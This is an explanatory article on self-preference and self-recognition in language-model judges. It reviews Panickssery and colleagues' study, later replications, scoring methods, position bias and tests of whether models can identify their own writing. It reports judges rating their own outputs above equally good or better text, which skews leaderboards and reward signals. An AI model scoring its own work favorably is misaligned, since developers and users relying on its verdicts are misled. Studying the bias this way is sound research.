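# Self-recognition and self-preference in language-model judges

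## What are self-preference and self-recognition?

Companies and researchers now use large language models (LLMs) to grade the output of other language models. A model in this role is called a judge, an evaluator or an "LLM-as-a-judge". Judges often rate text they generated above equally good text by other models or by people, a tendency called self-preference. Some models can also pick out their own text when asked to, which is called self-recognition. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that a judge favors its own text because it recognizes the text as its own. If so, disguising who wrote a text should weaken the bias, but if judges merely favor the sort of wording they tend to produce, a disguise that leaves the wording familiar will do little.

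### What a judge does

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, give a typical case. They asked two chatbots what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B gave variations on "increasing the money supply". Vicuna-13B explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. They then gave GPT-4 both conversations in one prompt, told it to judge them impartially on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and asked for a verdict of A, B or a tie. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation and chose Vicuna.

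The method became popular because it is cheap and agrees fairly well with human opinion. When Zheng and colleagues excluded ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the experts themselves. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that an LLM judge costs orders of magnitude less than a human annotator, and lists ranking chatbots, filtering candidate answers and triaging documents among the everyday uses of LLM judges.

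Benchmarks are the most visible use of language-model judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes one built from 500 hard user prompts, in which GPT-4 compares each model's answer with a baseline answer from another version of GPT-4. A judge that favors GPT-4's style would give every competitor a lower score.

A judge's bias matters more in training. *CriticGen* (2026) notes that developers use judges as reward models. The judge scores another model's attempts, and training pushes that model toward whatever scores well, including whatever the judge overrates. Some systems use the same model in both roles. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a model that reasons about sound writes several lines of reasoning for each question, and a copy of it compares them in pairs. The reward for each line of reasoning is its average result in those comparisons, plus a reward for a correct final answer. Because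 the model wrote every candidate, a blanket preference for its own text would cancel out, but repeated rounds of training could still reinforce a preference for its most typical phrasing.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations in which judges check answers against a list of yes/no criteria. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points relative to a panel of judges, and a gap of that size can reorder the top of a leaderboard.

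### When favoring oneself is a mistake

Self-preference in the plain sense means only that a judge favors text that the same model generated. That can be the right verdict. A strong model that compares its answers with those of a weak one ought to choose its own most of the time, and a raw win rate cannot separate merit from bias. Harmful self-preference is the part that merit does not explain: the judge favors its own text although the alternative is better, or although its own answer is wrong. (Some papers say "illegitimate".)

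Measuring the harmful part of self-preference requires an outside standard of quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. It counted how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs, each with exactly one correct answer. Its own answer is correct in 70 pairs, and it chooses itself in 65 of those. In the other 30, it chooses itself 12 times. Its raw self-preference is 77%, but most of that is accurate judging. The harmful rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. This rate can still mislead, because a judge that could not solve a problem may also misjudge the answers to it, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) set out to remove this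 confound.

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so researchers compare a judge's verdicts with those of other readers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) holds a medical answer fixed and tests whether the model that wrote it ranks it higher than outside judges do. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 agreed with the voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to a rival's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. Their measure of bias is the difference, 0.52.

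The difference in quality between two answers can be slight. In one of their cases, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see the user's surroundings and then gave a list, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred GPT-3.5's direct answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own. Both answers are fine, and choosing between them is a matter of taste.

### Recognition is a separate question

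Self-recognition is a model's ability to distinguish text it generated from text by other models or people. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" only to mean that the same model, given different prompts, writes the text and reads it. The term does not imply self-awareness.

In both the preference test and the recognition test, the model sees a news article and two unlabeled summaries, one of which it wrote. To measure preference, the researchers ask which summary is better. To measure recognition, they tell the model that it wrote some of the summaries and others wrote the rest, then ask which one it wrote.

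A model can therefore prefer its own text without recognizing it, so evidence that a judge favors its own text does not show that it recognizes that text. For example, a model that writes in bullet points and rates them highly will favor its own answers over prose of equal quality, but it may do no better than chance when asked which answer it wrote. A model might also identify its own writing reliably and still grade it fairly.

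### Turning verdicts into scores

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two texts and chooses one. In individual scoring, it receives one text and rates it or answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether it wrote the text. Zheng and colleagues point out drawbacks to both methods. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while separate ratings can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

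Researchers often want more than the bare verdict, and they get it from the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every candidate. If the judge must reply "A" or "B", the score for text A is

score(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens. The score for A is then 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80, whereas a verdict alone would show only that A won.

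Ratings work in a similar way. If a judge puts probability 0.1 on a rating of 3, 0.6 on 4 and 0.3 on 5, its score is the weighted average, 4.2. To compare these ratings with pairwise scores, Panickssery and colleagues divide the rating of the judge's own text by the sum of the two ratings. A 4.2 for its own text and a 3.8 for the other give 0.525. The conversion pulls scores toward 0.5, and even a 5 against a 1 yields only 0.83, so a small self-preference score from individual ratings doesn't necessarily mean a small bias.

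Pairwise scores have a different weakness, position bias, which is a judge's tendency to choose a text because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results 65% of the time. Claude-v1 did so only 24% of the time, mostly because it favored whichever answer came first.

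Newer judges vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects them. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50% for 21 judges, and found a deviation of 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The bias can also favor the second answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second text, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral. Studies of self-preference most need pairs of answers that are close in quality, and position matters most in those pairs, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

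The usual way to correct for position bias is to run every comparison twice, with the order swapped, and average the scores. Suppose a judge gives its own text a score of 0.80 when that text comes first and 0.55 when it comes second. Its self-preference score is (0.80 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.675, where 0.5 would mean no preference. Coming first raised the text's score by 0.25, and averaging cancels that advantage. A judge with the same bias toward the first position but no preference between the texts would give 0.625 and 0.375, which average to 0.5.

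The average hides whether the judge changed its verdict when the order changed. Scores of 0.95 and 0.40 also average 0.675, but they favor different answers. Some researchers therefore count verdicts instead. Zheng and colleagues award a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and treat a split as a tie. Chen and colleagues are slightly more lenient and also award a win if an answer wins in one order and ties in the other.

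The choice between a strict count and averaging matters most for weak judges. Panickssery and colleagues found that swapping the order of the options reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of comparisons, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. A strict count would discard nearly all of Llama 2's data. Averaging keeps the data, but the result then depends on small differences in probability, because the verdicts themselves mostly followed position.

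### Perplexity, or how familiar a text is

Perplexity, also computed from token probabilities, measures how surprising a text is to a particular model. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each token based on the tokens before it.

Suppose a model gives each token in a two-token continuation of "The sky is" a probability of 0.5. The geometric mean is 0.5 and the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely words at every step. If another two-token continuation starts with the same token but ends on an odd one with probability 0.02, its geometric mean is only 0.1 and its perplexity is 10.

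Text has low perplexity for a model when the model assigns high probability to the wording. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by choosing tokens to which it assigned high probability. But perplexity doesn't measure authorship. A bland sentence by another model can score just as low, and the same sentence can have different perplexity for different judges.

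### How researchers noticed the bias

Three studies in 2023 reported signs of self-preference, and each used a different name for it. Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology. They compared the win rates that model judges and people gave to six models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the judges that did also favored some other models. The researchers concluded that they could not tell from their data whether the bias was real. They thought a controlled test would be hard to run because rewriting an answer in another model's style tends to change its quality as well.

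In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), Koo, Lee and colleagues called self-preference "egocentric bias" and tested 16 models for it on 50 questions, hiding which model wrote each answer. GPT-4 scored 0.78 and ChatGPT 0.58, while random choice would score 0.24. Several other models scored near or below the random level, some because they seldom produced a usable verdict. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 may have preferred its own answers to those of much weaker models because its answers were better.

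Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, studied an older kind of judge, which isn't asked a question. It scores a summary by the log-probability that the model assigns to the summary's words, so a high score is nearly the same thing as low perplexity. They used 20 such evaluators, built on models including BART, T5 and GPT-2, to score summaries of news articles. The evaluators tended to give inflated scores to summaries from their own underlying model, especially when the evaluator and the model that wrote the summary matched in size and training. Some self-preference is almost built into this kind of score. This is also a very clear example of preference without recognition, since no step in the procedure has the model identify an author.

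### How the two might be connected

Chat models that write out a verdict are harder to interpret. Several mechanisms would produce a pattern in which the models best at recognizing their own text also favor it most.

Recognition may cause preference, with the judge noticing signs that it wrote a text and raising the score because of them. Panickssery and colleagues favor this explanation, and they tested it by fine-tuning models (training them further on a small set of examples) to recognize their own writing better.

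Familiar wording may cause both self-preference and self-recognition. A judge could rate low-perplexity text highly and also pick that text when asked which one it wrote. Preference and recognition would then rise together without either causing the other. Wataoka and colleagues argue that familiarity causes the bias, which implies that a judge should favor equally familiar text by another author just as much. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) treats familiarity and recognition as rival explanations.

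A judge may also prefer its own text simply because that text is better. This can look like self-recognition, because a model that usually writes the better text will usually be right if it claims the better text as its own. Chen and colleagues find that much of the self-preference of capable models is justified by the quality of their text.

These accounts can each be partly true, and the distinction between recognition and familiarity is less clear than it looks. Panickssery and colleagues raise the case of a judge that recognizes its own writing by its verbosity. Verbosity would then predict both recognition and preference, as a shared cause would, but it would also be how the judge recognizes its writing. Trimming the texts to equal length would therefore remove both the supposed confounder and the recognition. To separate recognition from familiarity, an experimenter has to change the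 stated author but keep the words, or change the words but keep the author.

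## How was self-recognition first linked to self-preference?

The 2023 studies found signs of self-preference but did not test whether recognition caused it. Panickssery and colleagues tested this in a paper for NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. They measured recognition and preference in the same models on the same texts, then trained two of the models to recognize their own writing better and checked whether self-preference also rose.

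### The summaries and the two questions

The researchers worked with news summaries, which models often grade in benchmarks and in training. They sampled 1,000 articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail (CNN), which include a human-written summary of every article. XSUM summaries are a single sentence, while CNN summaries are a few short lines of highlights.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarized each article in the matching format, with at most 30 words for XSUM and three or four lines of under 20 words each for CNN. The researchers then removed some easy giveaways by deleting openings such as "Here are some highlights", removing bullet points, and making the punctuation and initial capitals match those of the human summaries.

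Each judge compared its own summary with one by another model or a person. It answered separate prompts about authorship and preference, so it could not see its authorship answer when it gave its preference. But the prompts were otherwise very similar, with the same system prompt and layout, and both required the answer "1" or "2". The scores are averages over both orders of the summaries.

### Scores before any training

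Only GPT-4 was clearly able to pick out its own summaries, with a reported accuracy of 73.5%. Its average recognition scores were 0.672 on XSUM and 0.747 on CNN. The mean of the two, about 0.71, is slightly below the reported accuracy, probably because the scores average the judge's confidence instead of counting correct answers.

The other two models performed close to chance. GPT-3.5 scored 0.535 on XSUM and 0.481 on CNN, and Llama 2 scored 0.514 and 0.505. The paper states that all three models are more than 50% accurate, but GPT-3.5 exceeds 50% only when the two datasets are pooled, and then by about one percentage point.

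All three models were best at distinguishing their own summaries from human ones. Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's. GPT-4 was no better at distinguishing its summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less similar models to be easier to tell apart.

GPT-4 also had the strongest self-preference, with scores of 0.705 on XSUM and 0.912 on CNN. GPT-3.5 favored its own summaries on XSUM (0.582) but favored the alternatives on CNN (0.431). Llama 2 scored near 0.5 on both. Self-preference, like self-recognition, was strongest when the models compared their own summaries with human ones.

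The order of the summaries affected many of these answers. When the summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed 9% of its preferences on CNN, while Llama 2 reversed nearly all of its own. Llama 2 was therefore choosing by position, which explains its score of 0.505 on CNN.

The researchers also showed the judges one summary at a time and asked whether they had written it. Recognition got worse, as expected without a second summary for comparison. GPT-4 nearly always answered no, and its average confidence in "yes" stayed below 0.2 for every source, including itself. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did the opposite, averaging above 0.7 for every source. When the researchers compared confidence across summaries, only GPT-4 still distinguished between sources to any useful degree.

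### Was the preference deserved?

The researchers hired 20 people with humanities degrees to compare the quality of the models' summaries, and collected 900 judgments, three for each pair. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 in 57% of the judgments and Llama 2 in 63%, and GPT-3.5 beat Llama 2 in 58%. These gaps are much smaller than GPT-4's self-preference, and the researchers concluded that the models' self-preference was out of proportion to the difference in quality.

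The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because people disagree about small differences, which pulls win rates toward 50%. Suppose GPT-4's summary is slightly better in 90% of pairs, and people choose the better summary 60% of the time. GPT-4 would then win 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the human judgments. A more discerning judge could choose GPT-4's summary in 90% of pairs without any bias. The annotators also did not rate the human-written summaries, against which the models favored themselves most.

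Panickssery and colleagues also made an argument that does not need human ratings, most directly in an April 2024 preprint. Suppose models A and B both judge the same two summaries, one written by each model. If A gives its own summary a score of 0.7, it gives B's 0.3. If B agrees, it also gives its own summary 0.3, and the two self-preference scores add up to 1. But if B gives its own summary 0.6, they add up to 1.3. Each model then rates its own summary higher than the other model does, and they cannot both be right. The researchers found that the scores added up to more than 1 for every pair of models, so at least one judge in each pair seems to have been biased.

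This reasoning assumes that both judges can assess quality. If A correctly gives its better summary 0.8 and B guesses, B gives its own summary 0.5 and the sum is again 1.3, although neither model favors itself. Llama 2 was guessing on CNN, so a sum above 1 there is weak evidence of bias. The argument is more convincing for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but it doesn't show which of them is biased or why. They might have different tastes and write to suit them.

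The excess also nearly vanishes when the judges rate summaries one at a time, partly because converting ratings into shares compresses the differences. On XSUM, GPT-4 scored 0.510 against GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.496 against GPT-4, which sum to 1.006. Researchers still dispute whether any of the preference was undeserved. In a 2026 re-test with proxy answers (answers of matched correctness from other models), Roytburg and colleagues found that neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 showed an excess preference for its own worse summaries.

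### Training models to recognize their own summaries

If recognition causes preference, then improving a model's recognition should make it favor itself more. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but not GPT-4, to identify their own summaries. They took 500 articles from one dataset, paired the model's summary of each with the three alternatives, and trained the model to output the number of its own summary. They tested each model on the other 500 articles and on the dataset it had not trained on. Other runs used only 2 or 10 examples.

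The table gives the average scores for GPT-3.5. The last six rows show control runs, in which the model learned to compare summaries by some other property.

| Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference | CNN recognition | CNN preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognition, 10 examples from XSUM | 0.674 | 0.657 | 0.489 | 0.421 |
| Recognition, 500 from XSUM | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
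| Recognition, 10 examples from CNN | 0.649 | 0.627 | 0.587 | 0.487 |
| Recognition, 500 from CNN | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Length, XSUM | 0.572 | 0.567 | 0.474 | 0.427 |
| Length, CNN | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Vowel count, XSUM | 0.600 | 0.598 | 0.416 | 0.326 |
| Vowel count, CNN | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| Readability, XSUM | 0.405 | 0.399 | 0.505 | 0.531 |
| Readability, CNN | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |

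After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 became very good at recognizing its own summaries. Its self-preference rose by a similar amount, even though it was not trained to judge which summary was better. On CNN, it preferred the alternatives before training and chose its own summaries nearly every time afterwards. Training on XSUM alone also raised its scores on CNN, from 0.481 to 0.738 for recognition and from 0.431 to 0.750 for self-preference.

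When the researchers plotted self-recognition against self-preference for all the models, the points fell roughly along a rising straight line. The study is best known for this linear correlation.

Llama 2 fits the line much less well. The paper reports that both models exceeded 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples, but Llama 2's highest recognition score in any self-recognition run was 0.799, after training on two examples. Even in that run, it reversed 95% of its recognition answers when the order changed, so the score came from small differences in probability. After training on 500 CNN articles, Llama 2's recognition rose slightly on both datasets, to 0.556 on XSUM and 0.592 on CNN, but its self-preference fell to 0.434 on XSUM and stayed at 0.500 on CNN. The evidence that better recognition brings stronger preference therefore comes mostly from GPT-3.5.

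### What the control tasks show

Fine-tuning can change a model in many ways, and any of them might affect its preferences. To check for this, the researchers also trained both models to choose the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one. As two further controls, they trained the models to always answer "1" or to answer at random.

Several of these control tasks changed recognition a great deal, so they could not serve as a simple baseline in which neither recognition nor preference changed. After GPT-3.5 learned to pick the longer CNN summary, its recognition score on CNN fell from 0.481 to 0.169, and its preference score fell to 0.188. The control models showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference as the other models, which the researchers took as evidence that the link was not a side effect of recognition training.

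The controls show that self-recognition and self-preference scores move together under several kinds of training, but they are less useful for separating recognition from other explanations. For example, a GPT-3.5 that always answers "1" chooses the other text when the order is swapped, so both of its scores average 0.5. It therefore falls in the middle of the line regardless of how recognition and preference are related.

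The length result also suggests a more mundane explanation. The recognition and preference prompts look almost the same, so a model with enough training on one question may give the same answer to the other. If GPT-3.5's CNN summaries are usually the shorter ones, a model that keeps choosing the longer summary would score low on both questions. A model trained to output the number of its own summary might keep doing so when asked which one it prefers, which would raise its preference score without changing how it judges quality. In every GPT-3.5 run, the two scores are within 0.1 of each other, and after 500 articles of recognition training they are within 0.03.

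The individual ratings provide some evidence against this explanation. The model rates one summary at a time from 1 to 5, so it cannot simply repeat the number of its own summary. GPT-3.5's self-preference against human summaries on XSUM still rose from 0.528 to 0.753 after it trained on XSUM, roughly the score it would get by rating its own summaries three times as high as the human ones. Its score against Claude 2, whose summaries were not in the training pairs, rose from 0.499 to 0.598. So the training seems to have changed the ratings as well as the choice between "1" and "2". But training on readability also raised the score against human summaries, to 0.617, and the score against GPT-4 rose only slightly after recognition training, from 0.496 to 0.527.

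The controls also do not rule out that a judge recognizes its summaries by their length. Panickssery and colleagues argue in the preprint that recognition by length would not count against their hypothesis. That is a fair point, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute with this kind of control.

### Could the link run the other way?

Fine-tuning might have improved the models' summaries, in which case a model could have good reason to prefer its own and could recognize them by their quality. To check whether the summaries had improved, the researchers had judges compare them with summaries by the original versions of the models. The average preference score for the fine-tuned models' summaries was 0.46, slightly below an even split, and the score exceeded 0.51 in only 22% of the combinations of judge and dataset.

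This makes improved writing an unlikely explanation. The average excludes some runs in which training had damaged the model's writing so badly that some summaries contained only the characters "1" and "2". Including those runs would presumably have lowered the average further.

The researchers say this test invalidates the reverse causal claim, but it addresses only one version of that claim. A judge might be unable to identify its own summary and name whichever one it prefers. Preference would then determine its recognition answers even if its writing had not improved, and comparing old and new summaries cannot detect this. The fine-tuning results are better evidence against this possibility, because the researchers trained recognition and saw preference change, at least in GPT-3.5.

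### True and swapped labels

The last experiment involved no training. The researchers again asked the judge which summary it preferred, but this time they added a note after each summary naming its source. In one version the names were correct, and in the other they were swapped, so the judge's own summary carried the other author's name.

On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary was 0.73 when the summaries were labeled with the correct names and 0.32 when the names were swapped, so it tended to choose whichever summary had its name on it. GPT-3.5 showed a smaller reversal, from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN, the names made little difference. GPT-4 scored 0.94 with correct names and 0.89 with swapped names, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.46 and 0.40.

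Llama 2 did not respond to the swap on either dataset. But adding labels raised its scores from near 0.5 on both datasets to above 0.8 on XSUM and 0.97 on CNN, whether the names were right or wrong. The labels evidently changed its answers for some reason other than whose name was on its summary.

The XSUM result is the study's most direct evidence that information about authorship can change a verdict, because the summaries stayed the same and only the names attached to them changed. But each summary came with an author's name, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 recognizes its own writing without a label. GPT-4 might also favor summaries labeled with its name because it associates that name with good work. A later experiment avoided this problem by using only the labels "your own" and "another language model", and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*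 reports that those labels alone shifted scores.

### A claim about models and a claim about texts

The hypothesis can mean either that making a model better at recognizing its own writing will make it favor itself more, or that a judge prefers a particular summary because it recognized that summary. Panickssery and colleagues focus on the first claim, which is about models rather than single texts, and their fine-tuning experiments test it.

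Training a model to recognize its own summaries could increase its self-preference even if the model never chooses a summary because it recognizes it as its own. The training might make the model more sensitive to its usual phrasing, so that it identifies its own summaries more often and also rates that phrasing more highly. Average recognition and average preference would then rise together.

The researchers did compare individual examples, using Kendall's τ. This statistic measures how often the example with the higher recognition score in a pair also has the higher preference score. A value of 1 means the two rankings always agree, 0 means they agree and disagree equally often, and -1 means they always disagree. Before training, GPT-3.5 had a τ of 0.41 on XSUM and 0.37 on CNN. If there are no ties, 0.41 means the rankings agree on about 70% of pairs. Every fine-tuned version in these runs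 also had a positive correlation, between 0.39 and 0.82.

The summaries that a judge most confidently identifies as its own tend to be the ones it most confidently prefers. But the highest correlation before training, 0.73, was for Llama 2 on XSUM, where its recognition score was only 0.514. Since the model could hardly recognize its own writing, something other than successful recognition must have linked its answers to the two questions, perhaps a feature of the summaries that influenced both.

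A reader who commented on Panickssery and colleagues' forum post about the study suggested one such factor. When a model judges an answer, it is implicitly answering the question again, and two runs of the same model are more likely to agree with each other than with a different model. The same would be true of a person who answered twice. With summaries, a judge might therefore prefer the one that includes the facts it would have picked itself, even if it had no idea who wrote it.

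The researchers acknowledge that their controls cannot settle the claim about single texts. They suggest rewording a model's text so that the model no longer recognizes it, then measuring whether the preference weakens. Mahbub and Feng (2025) later ran a test of this kind in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*.

They also describe their evidence for models as initial, and say that proving the causal link would require tools for examining a model's internal workings that did not yet exist. Their main experiments had no ground truth for summary quality, so they could not isolate the cases in which a judge chose its own summary even though it was worse. They reported no error bars or significance tests because they were unsure which tests suited their scores.

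Finally, the study covers only short news summaries. Its two datasets differ in style, but other kinds of writing may give different results. Panickssery and colleagues point to a 2023 experiment with ten-sentence fables in which GPT-3.5 recognized its own writing more accurately than GPT-4, which was right less than half the time.

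## How well can models identify their own writing?

Panickssery and colleagues reported that GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Other researchers later ran similar tests on newer models and found accuracy close to chance. By late 2026, the strongest models could almost always name the company whose model wrote an unlabeled text, at least for the three largest labs.

Much of this disagreement arises because the studies tested different claims, such as "an AI wrote this", "a model from my lab wrote this" and "I wrote this". A model can be very good at judging one and no better than chance at another. As of November 2026, the best models are excellent at spotting AI text and the style of a big lab, but they almost never correctly name the recent version that wrote a text, even when they wrote it themselves.

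*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) reports that accuracy varies with the kind of text, whether the model sees one text or a pair, and where the text appears in the prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results of an earlier test by Laine and colleagues as mixed overall, but clearly better than chance for some models.

### Security questions

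In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) tested ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, using a method based on the security questions a bank might use to check a caller's identity. They asked each model to write questions whose answers would help it tell its own reply from another model's. Many of the questions required an arbitrary answer, such as an invented entity with three unusual powers.

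All ten models then answered the questions without knowing their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or a company. They showed each model a question with two, three or five answers and told it to choose the one it had written. Each model made more than 45,000 choices, with the answers in varying orders.

Picking one answer out of five is harder than picking one out of two, so the researchers needed a common scale. They assumed that a model gives each answer a hidden score, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and chooses the answer with the highest score. The average score is 0 for other models' answers and X for the model's own, where X measures its ability to recognize itself. If X is 0, the model is guessing. If X is 1, it will choose its own answer 76% of the time from two answers, 63% from three and 49% from five, so those three results all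 indicate the same ability.

Several models did better than chance on this scale, but others did worse. Failure to recognize their own answers would not explain the low scores, because it should produce a score of about 50% against one alternative. Results for individual pairs suggest that the models were choosing the stronger model's answer rather than recognizing their own. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, so both mostly chose Opus's. Across the panel, weaker models tended to choose the answers of stronger ones, and their order of preference resembled public leaderboards, with GPT-4 as the main exception.

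Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models were choosing the answer they thought best, which would make a strong model seem to recognize itself and a weak one seem unable to. The percentages for Opus and GPT-3.5 add up to 118, but they would add up to 100 if the two models always chose the same answer. The excess could reflect a little self-recognition, but as with the similar sums in Panickssery and colleagues' preprint, guessing or a difference in taste could also explain it.

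The researchers also changed the prompt to ask which answer the model preferred, and the overall pattern stayed the same. This counts against the idea that recognition causes preference, because the models here seem to answer the recognition question by picking the text they prefer. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* likewise reports that models more often claim authorship of text they judge to be higher quality.

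On a few security questions, a model identified its own answer more than 90% of the time, often because it had opened with a stock preamble, refused to answer or used unusual formatting. No more than five models scored above 70% on any one question, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves. Davidson and colleagues therefore found no general or consistent self-recognition, though they thought a series of well-chosen questions might identify a particular model.

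Position bias made the results harder to interpret. Opus favored the last answer, and the small Llama 3 model favored the first. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no position bias with two answers but strongly favored the last one when there were more. For these models, longer answers made the bias worse.

### Why always answering "no" scores 90%

A year later, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the matter in *Know Thyself?* by testing ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Because the improvement over guessing seemed small, they doubted the positive results of Panickssery and colleagues and those of Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, who had studied a Llama 3 model.

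Each of the ten models wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. The prompts covered creative writing, technical explanation and opinion. Every model then read all 1,000 texts of each length, one at a time. In one task, it answered yes or no to whether it had written the text, and in the other, it chose the author from a list of the ten models.

The model being tested wrote only 100 of the 1,000 texts in each set, so a model that always answers "no" would score 90% without recognizing anything. Most of the models scored below that. The average was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones.

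However, a model that scores below 90% may still be able to recognize its own writing. Suppose a model answers yes to 80 of its own 100 texts and to 150 of the 900 others. It can tell them apart, since it answers yes to 80% of its own texts and only 17% of the rest. But it gets 80 + 750 = 830 of the 1,000 answers right, so its accuracy is 83%, lower than the 90% it would get by always answering no.

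The F1 score is a better measure than accuracy. It combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of its own texts that it identifies. The imaginary model would have an F1 of about 48%. A model that always answers yes would get 18%, and one that always answers no would get zero. All ten real models scored below 30%, so their failure is not just a result of using accuracy as the measure.

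The models failed in different ways. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never labeled any text as their own, while GLM-4.5 labeled nearly half of all the texts as its own. Gemini mostly answered no for short texts and yes for long ones. The lowest accuracy on the long texts was 11.4%, close to the 10% a model would get by always answering yes.

The models did no better on the second task, naming the right author 10–11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves on the longer texts, and five did on the shorter ones. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it was right about all of its own texts and wrong about all the others.

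Telling the models that one of the ten had written the text made little difference. When the researchers asked "Who are you?", nine of the ten named the right model family every time, so a failure to name their own model family doesn't explain their poor results. The exception was GLM-4.5, which called itself Claude in half of its answers.

To look for an explanation, Bai and colleagues read the reasoning that four of the models wrote out. These models often described GPT, Claude and Gemini as top-tier and associated them with good writing, so they attributed well-written texts to one of the three. This resembles the habit that Davidson and colleagues found, except that the models here considered reputation as well as quality. The reasoning also contained mistakes about model names. For example, GPT-5 sometimes rejected "gpt-5" as a possible author, saying that no such model had been released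 yet.

### Human or AI?

In November 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues obtained very different results in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave models a single text, without tools, writing samples or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. They tested several versions of that question, only some of which bear on self-recognition.

The easiest version of the task is to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In one test, 72 models made this judgment on 860 documents. They judged the prose and the ideas separately, since a person may put a model's ideas into words, or a model may do the same with a person's ideas. A model was counted as correct only if it got both judgments right, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 27%, GPT-5.2, from 2025, scored 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, scored 91%.

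More capable models tend to be better at identifying their own writing. Among the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, the correlation between that score and accuracy was 0.94.

The 0.94 correlation with capability is for telling AI text from human text, not for self-recognition. A model can be good at telling the two apart but poor at finer distinctions. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each classified the prose correctly about 93% of the time. But when the researchers asked which lab's model had written a text (Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's), Opus was right 98% of the time and Sol only 59%.

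Some tests described as self-recognition may measure only the difference between human and AI text. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) tests whether a model's internal activations can be used to distinguish the model's summaries of news articles from human ones. A signal that separates the two is present in nearly all of the model's layers. But when the only alternative is human, a detector of AI writing in general would do just as well as a detector of the model's own writing. The three models that Panickssery and colleagues tested also recognized their own summaries best when the alternatives were written by humans.

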